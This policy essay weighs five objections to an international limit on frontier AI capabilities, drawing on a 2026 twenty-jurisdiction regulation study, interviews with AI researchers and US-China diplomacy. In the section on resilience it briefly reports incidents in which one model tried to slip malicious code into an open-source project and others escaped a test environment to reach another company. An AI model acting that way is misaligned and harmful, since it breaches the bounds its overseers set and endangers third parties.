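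A government could accept all of campaigners' claims about the danger and still have other priorities. Suppose the annual chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a billion people is 0.1%. The expected toll is a million deaths a year, more than the roughly 600,000 from malaria. If a small country's diplomats could reduce the risk by one part in a thousand, they would save an expected 1,000 lives a year worldwide. If the same effort spent on malaria would save 5,000 lives at home, the government has a good reason to choose malaria. A government that could cut the risk by a tenth would save an expected 100,000 lives a year, which would be a good reason to choose AI instead.

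In practice, the two rarely compete so directly, because a state without a frontier developer can sign a limit on frontier models without giving up an industry or a health programme. It also has something to lose if others don't sign. Schwab and colleagues cite research suggesting that the countries least able to detect AI failures would have the most trouble coping with them.

The Global South does not have a single position either. Kenya joined the leaders' call in September, Sierra Leone signed the Paris declaration, and Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria, neither of which has passed, contain some of the most demanding duties on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and had no rules that met the study's criteria.

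Modi's point is therefore a sound objection for most governments to making the threshold a priority. It is much weaker for the United States and China, whose decisions would change the risk most. Other states might reasonably ask for something in return for their support, such as access to computing power and to the models that a limit still allows.

### Danger depends on use, so societies should build resilience

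In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against relying on capability limits. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies and public bodies take much longer to build useful products with them, reorganise their work and satisfy safety rules. On this view, a capable system becomes dangerous mainly when people give it power, and people can decide how much to give it.

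Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model can't tell whether the user plans to sell shoes or steal passwords, because the text may be the same. A developer therefore can't remove the harmful ability without removing the useful one. Email filters, browsers and staff training can stop the theft whoever wrote the message, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few providers, because such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and because everyone would then depend on those providers and be affected if they failed.

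In November 2025, they published a joint essay with forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agreed that a strong form of AGI, if developed and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They mainly disagree about whether such an AGI is coming soon. A threshold that took effect only if one approached would be compatible with both views.

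#### What twenty jurisdictions regulate

The study by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, appears to support Narayanan and Kapoor. Five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries or territories and the European Union for rules on general-purpose AI, excluding defence and national security. They asked outside experts to check each jurisdiction's results. By 30 July they had found 101 relevant texts containing 382 provisions, only 22% of which were in binding law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding AI rules of their own that met the criteria.

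Most of the prohibitions limited uses rather than capabilities. In the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions dealt with manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Across all twenty jurisdictions, only one prohibition covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered offensive hacking, although both are among the six risk domains that the Global Call's workshops agreed on.

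But the researchers chose these jurisdictions because none hosts a frontier developer. A Brazilian court can punish someone in Brazil who misuses a model, but it can't easily stop a training run in California. The study found that duties mostly fall on banks, online platforms and public bodies that existing regulators already supervise. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks these states should concentrate on how people deploy AI, and the study concludes that they largely do so already. This focus probably reflects whom their regulators can reach more than where legislators think the danger lies.

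The study also shows how weak rules on use can be. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% don't mention any way of detecting a breach. Only about eight of the remaining 56 or so (14%) name a monitor other than the regulated party. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

#### Where resilience is enough

The incidents of July 2026 offer evidence on both sides. When Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, a human reviewer rejected it, the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from inside a test environment, so the pace at which businesses were adopting AI made no difference. Nobody had deliberately given those models the power to break into another company.

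Resilience also takes time to build, and a threshold can provide some of that time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders can repair 100 a week. If everyone gets the model at the same time, attackers can exploit all 1,000 flaws. If defenders get it 30 days earlier, they can repair about 430 first, and with 90 days they can repair all of them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a similar delay for safety testing, in a US executive order of 2 June that asks companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of tests before general release. Lobbyists reportedly got the period cut from 90 days.

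Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against using a capability ban to prevent ordinary misuse, such as fraud, which societies can detect and recover from. Their case is weaker against a threshold meant to prevent loss of control of AI, which could cause irreversible harm. Resilience also does not replace international agreement, because attackers can use the same model against countries with good or poor defences.

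### A line drawn by the leaders protects their lead

A company that leads in AI has an interest in rules that stop others from catching up. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" inside companies, among companies and governments, and eventually with China. The same month, Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) accepted that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but "not as cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing".

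Chinese observers had a particular reason to be suspicious of the September proposal. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) reported that Anthropic had published a policy paper in May advising Washington to take tougher measures to slow China's AI development. The newspaper, which belongs to China's science ministry, thought Anthropic should have advocated dialogue and cooperation instead. Someone who had read the policy paper could easily take the September proposal as another attempt to hold China back.

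Some Chinese researchers share this distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu fears a society in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only feeble versions. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and writes that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He also dislikes the race, but reasons that other companies would build the same systems even if he slowed down, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

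Whether a limit protects the leaders depends on its design. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on some agreed scale, a rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a year. A cap of 110 for everybody would stop the leader after one year and the rival after three, by which time the leader would have lost its advantage.

| Rule | Likely effect on the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| The same cap for every developer | It shrinks as rivals reach the cap |
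| An expensive licence for large models | It grows, because smaller companies can less easily afford the licence |
| A ban on new models above a certain level, with existing ones exempt | It stays, because only the leader has models above that level |
| Restrictions on selling chips to rivals | It grows |

A $20 million licence would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% at one that brings in $100 million. Even with the common cap, an overhang could let the leader quickly restore its advantage once the cap ended.

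Some evidence suggests that companies don't generally want binding limits. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review duties on the largest developers. But a company can oppose a law that others write and still favour a limit it helps to design. Companies can also profit from having no limit. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the story of a race with China protects American firms from regulation, because they can present any demand for accountability as a threat to the national interest.

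For countries without a leading developer, unlimited development could be even worse than a limit that favours the leaders. A former British defence secretary argues in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that Britain's sovereignty over AI depends on prohibiting superintelligence. If a foreign company or government built a system that nobody else could match or control, Britain would have little influence over its use.

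The objection that an international limit would entrench the current leaders in AI is therefore a good one if the leaders write the limit and measure compliance themselves. India had a similarly good objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempted the existing nuclear powers. But the risk of entrenchment does not justify leaving the leaders in AI without any limit. Negotiators could reduce much of that risk by setting the same level for every developer, covering models that companies keep for internal use, and giving independent testers access. The objection would still apply to a limit based mainly on denying chips to China.

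### States will not accept outside control or risk losing a race

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, defended national sovereignty at the UN Security Council and said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The day before, President Trump had promised the General Assembly an AI verification system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. So the administration objected more to an international authority over American AI than to international checks in general.

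The other half of the objection is fear of China. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) says the United States risks falling behind if it slows down and China doesn't. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same case and praises Trump's instincts on the race. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the lead would disappear if every American developer stopped for seven months while Chinese developers continued at their usual pace. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks reduces that lead by much less than the length of the delay, because its American competitors are still training models.

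China and the United States could support different institutions even if they feared the same accidents. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that China spent the year catching up, building a rival governance body and investing in open-source models, while employees of American companies were asking Washington to help control the pace of the race. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) dates from July, the month the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance.

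#### What changed in 2026

Washington's position on controlling AI at home has changed more than its position at the UN. In June, according to Axios, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. Chatham House notes that OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. A government that removes a model from the market has accepted that some AI should not be available without safeguards, even if it hasn't defined the threshold.

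The United States still has no mandatory national framework for AI companies, and its new controls don't bind the government itself. A directive of 5 June instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. The administration is therefore unlikely to accept limits easily from a foreign inspector.

In September, the talks with China produced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and in November a vague agreement on "joint guardrails". The two governments now discuss AI risks directly, without giving any power to the UN, which gives them another route to a limit. But the talks have not changed the US position that Kratsios described in 2025. Trump again rejected international governance of AI in September, and the United States joined neither the leaders' call nor the Paris declaration.

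#### Limits without a central authority

Mutual inspection might be enough. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors watch them destroy missiles, but neither handed control of its arsenal to an international body. The United States and China could enforce the same AI threshold on their own companies and check each other's compliance. They would still have to admit foreign inspectors, which is a large concession, but Kratsios's objection to central control would not apply.

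Wagman responds to the fear of losing the race by arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also under restraint, so the comparison with a unilateral pause is misleading. If both countries stopped for a year, the seven-month lead would remain roughly seven months, though it could shrink or grow depending on whether Chinese researchers used the pause better or worse than their rivals.

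Harding, one of the experts in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argues that AI has no finish line after which one nation has won, and that leaders who believe in one will refuse to slow down or help anyone else. This is persuasive for commerce, where countries can keep overtaking one another. It is less reassuring about recursive self-improvement, which could turn a small lead into a very large one before other countries had time to respond. A government that fears this won't stop racing just because there is no clear finish line.

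Other countries can encourage the United States and China but can't replace them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs both countries on board. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that America's aggressive approach to China could lead to conflict and undo progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

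Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that an AI crisis could change governments' minds and make significant international change possible, so states should have treaty texts, including agreed red lines, ready to adopt quickly. Preparing these texts is a sensible precaution and much easier to start than a treaty. But it does little good if the first real crisis is irreversible, so supporters of a threshold want agreement beforehand.

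The United States' refusal to accept outside control is a strong objection to an international authority, at least under the current administration, but a weaker one to a threshold that the United States and China enforce on each other. The AI race is a good reason for either country not to stop alone, which makes it more important to find out whether the other would stop too.

### The line will be too early, too late or in the wrong place

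Legislators who have already set thresholds disagree on where they belong. According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's 10²⁵ operations, and a model that meets it must also be among the most advanced and pose severe risks to be covered. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's stricter rules but outside Korea's.

AI researchers have their own doubts, which Field and colleagues recorded in a study published in March 2026. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits. Field and colleagues asked them how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, what the risks were, and which red lines should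 trigger a major response. In some interviews, they also asked about a treaty under which AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves autonomously.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics were more divided and more often expected major obstacles. All the frontier-company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement. One doctoral student said that an academic who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People with such different expectations would struggle to agree on how close a dangerous threshold is.

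The interviewees were also split on red lines for autonomous research. Even supporters thought a line would be hard to specify precisely, time well and implement. One frontier researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules, and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

A former frontier researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule doesn't allow for harmless exceptions, but it is harder for a company to argue its way around. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being prompted. One at a non-profit wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed.

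The study is useful for the reasons participants gave, but it can't show how many AI researchers hold each view. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks and recommendations, and one researcher working alone developed the categories for the answers. Even a random sample of 25 would leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The interviews took place before the containment failures and rapid advances of 2026, which could have persuaded some participants that a line was urgent and others that it would already be out of date.

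#### Making mistakes cheaper

Negotiators may choose the wrong level, but they can limit the harm if they do. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes treating "pacing" as an if-then rule, under which governments would respond if AI companies substantially automated their research and this created serious risks. Until then, governments would specify which research activities matter and prepare to respond. If automated research turned out to be harmless, developers would have lost little.

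Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives five tests for government intervention. An intervention should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have small downsides or clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. It should also not disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulatory system that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A threshold that required more reporting when AI took over most of a company's research could pass all five tests. A permanent ban on AI above a certain level of general ability would probably fail the first, because it would also block a model that was better only at medicine or mathematics.

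A line set too early is more tolerable if crossing it has milder consequences. Suppose developers reach a new threshold every four months and must then stop for a two-month review. Each step would take six months instead of four, so progress would be a third slower. That is a substantial delay, but a mistaken review ends after two months, while a mistaken ban lasts until governments agree to lift it. A line set too late is harder to correct, because the length of the review hardly matters if a model has already escaped when it begins.

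Transparency would help governments choose a better threshold, because they would see how quickly companies were automating research. But a regulator could receive an accurate report that a company had begun recursive self-improvement and still have no authority to stop it.

Of the five objections, this one counts most directly against the threshold itself. It is strongest against a single, permanent threshold based on one measure, and weaker against one that governments can revise and that triggers closer inspection before a halt. But companies could more easily pressure governments to weaken a revisable threshold, so governments would have to decide in advance who could change it and on what evidence.

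### Whether states need the same priorities

Governments could accept the same threshold without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. Chinese officials might support it to keep an American company from dominating AI, and American officials to stop China from taking the lead. A British minister might fear losing control of superintelligence, while a Kenyan minister might mainly want foreign companies to answer for harm in Kenya. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term risks could cooperate on policy in the same way.

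Many citizens supported the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 because they wanted to stop radioactive fallout, while the American and Soviet governments also hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb. They didn't have to rank these reasons to agree on a treaty. But the treaty went only as far as their aims overlapped, and both countries continued testing underground. France and China, which had their own nuclear ambitions, refused to sign.

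Wagman would likewise start with the catastrophes that both the United States and China want to avoid, since the two are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship, military use or the values that AI should serve. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, sees cooperation already growing in forums whose members apply AI to the same problems without adopting uniform rules. That approach suits health or farming, where a project in one country can succeed even if another country has different rules. A capability threshold has to be more uniform, because a dangerous model from a country with a higher limit could harm all the others.

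Governments' different reasons for joining become a problem when circumstances change. A government that joined to stop a rival from winning the AI race has less reason to stay once it thinks it could win, while one that joined because it feared losing control of AI still has that reason, whoever is ahead. The two might sign up to the same threshold and disagree two years later about whether to lift it. States can agree on a threshold without ranking AI above poverty or climate change, but they need to settle beforehand what evidence would justify moving it.
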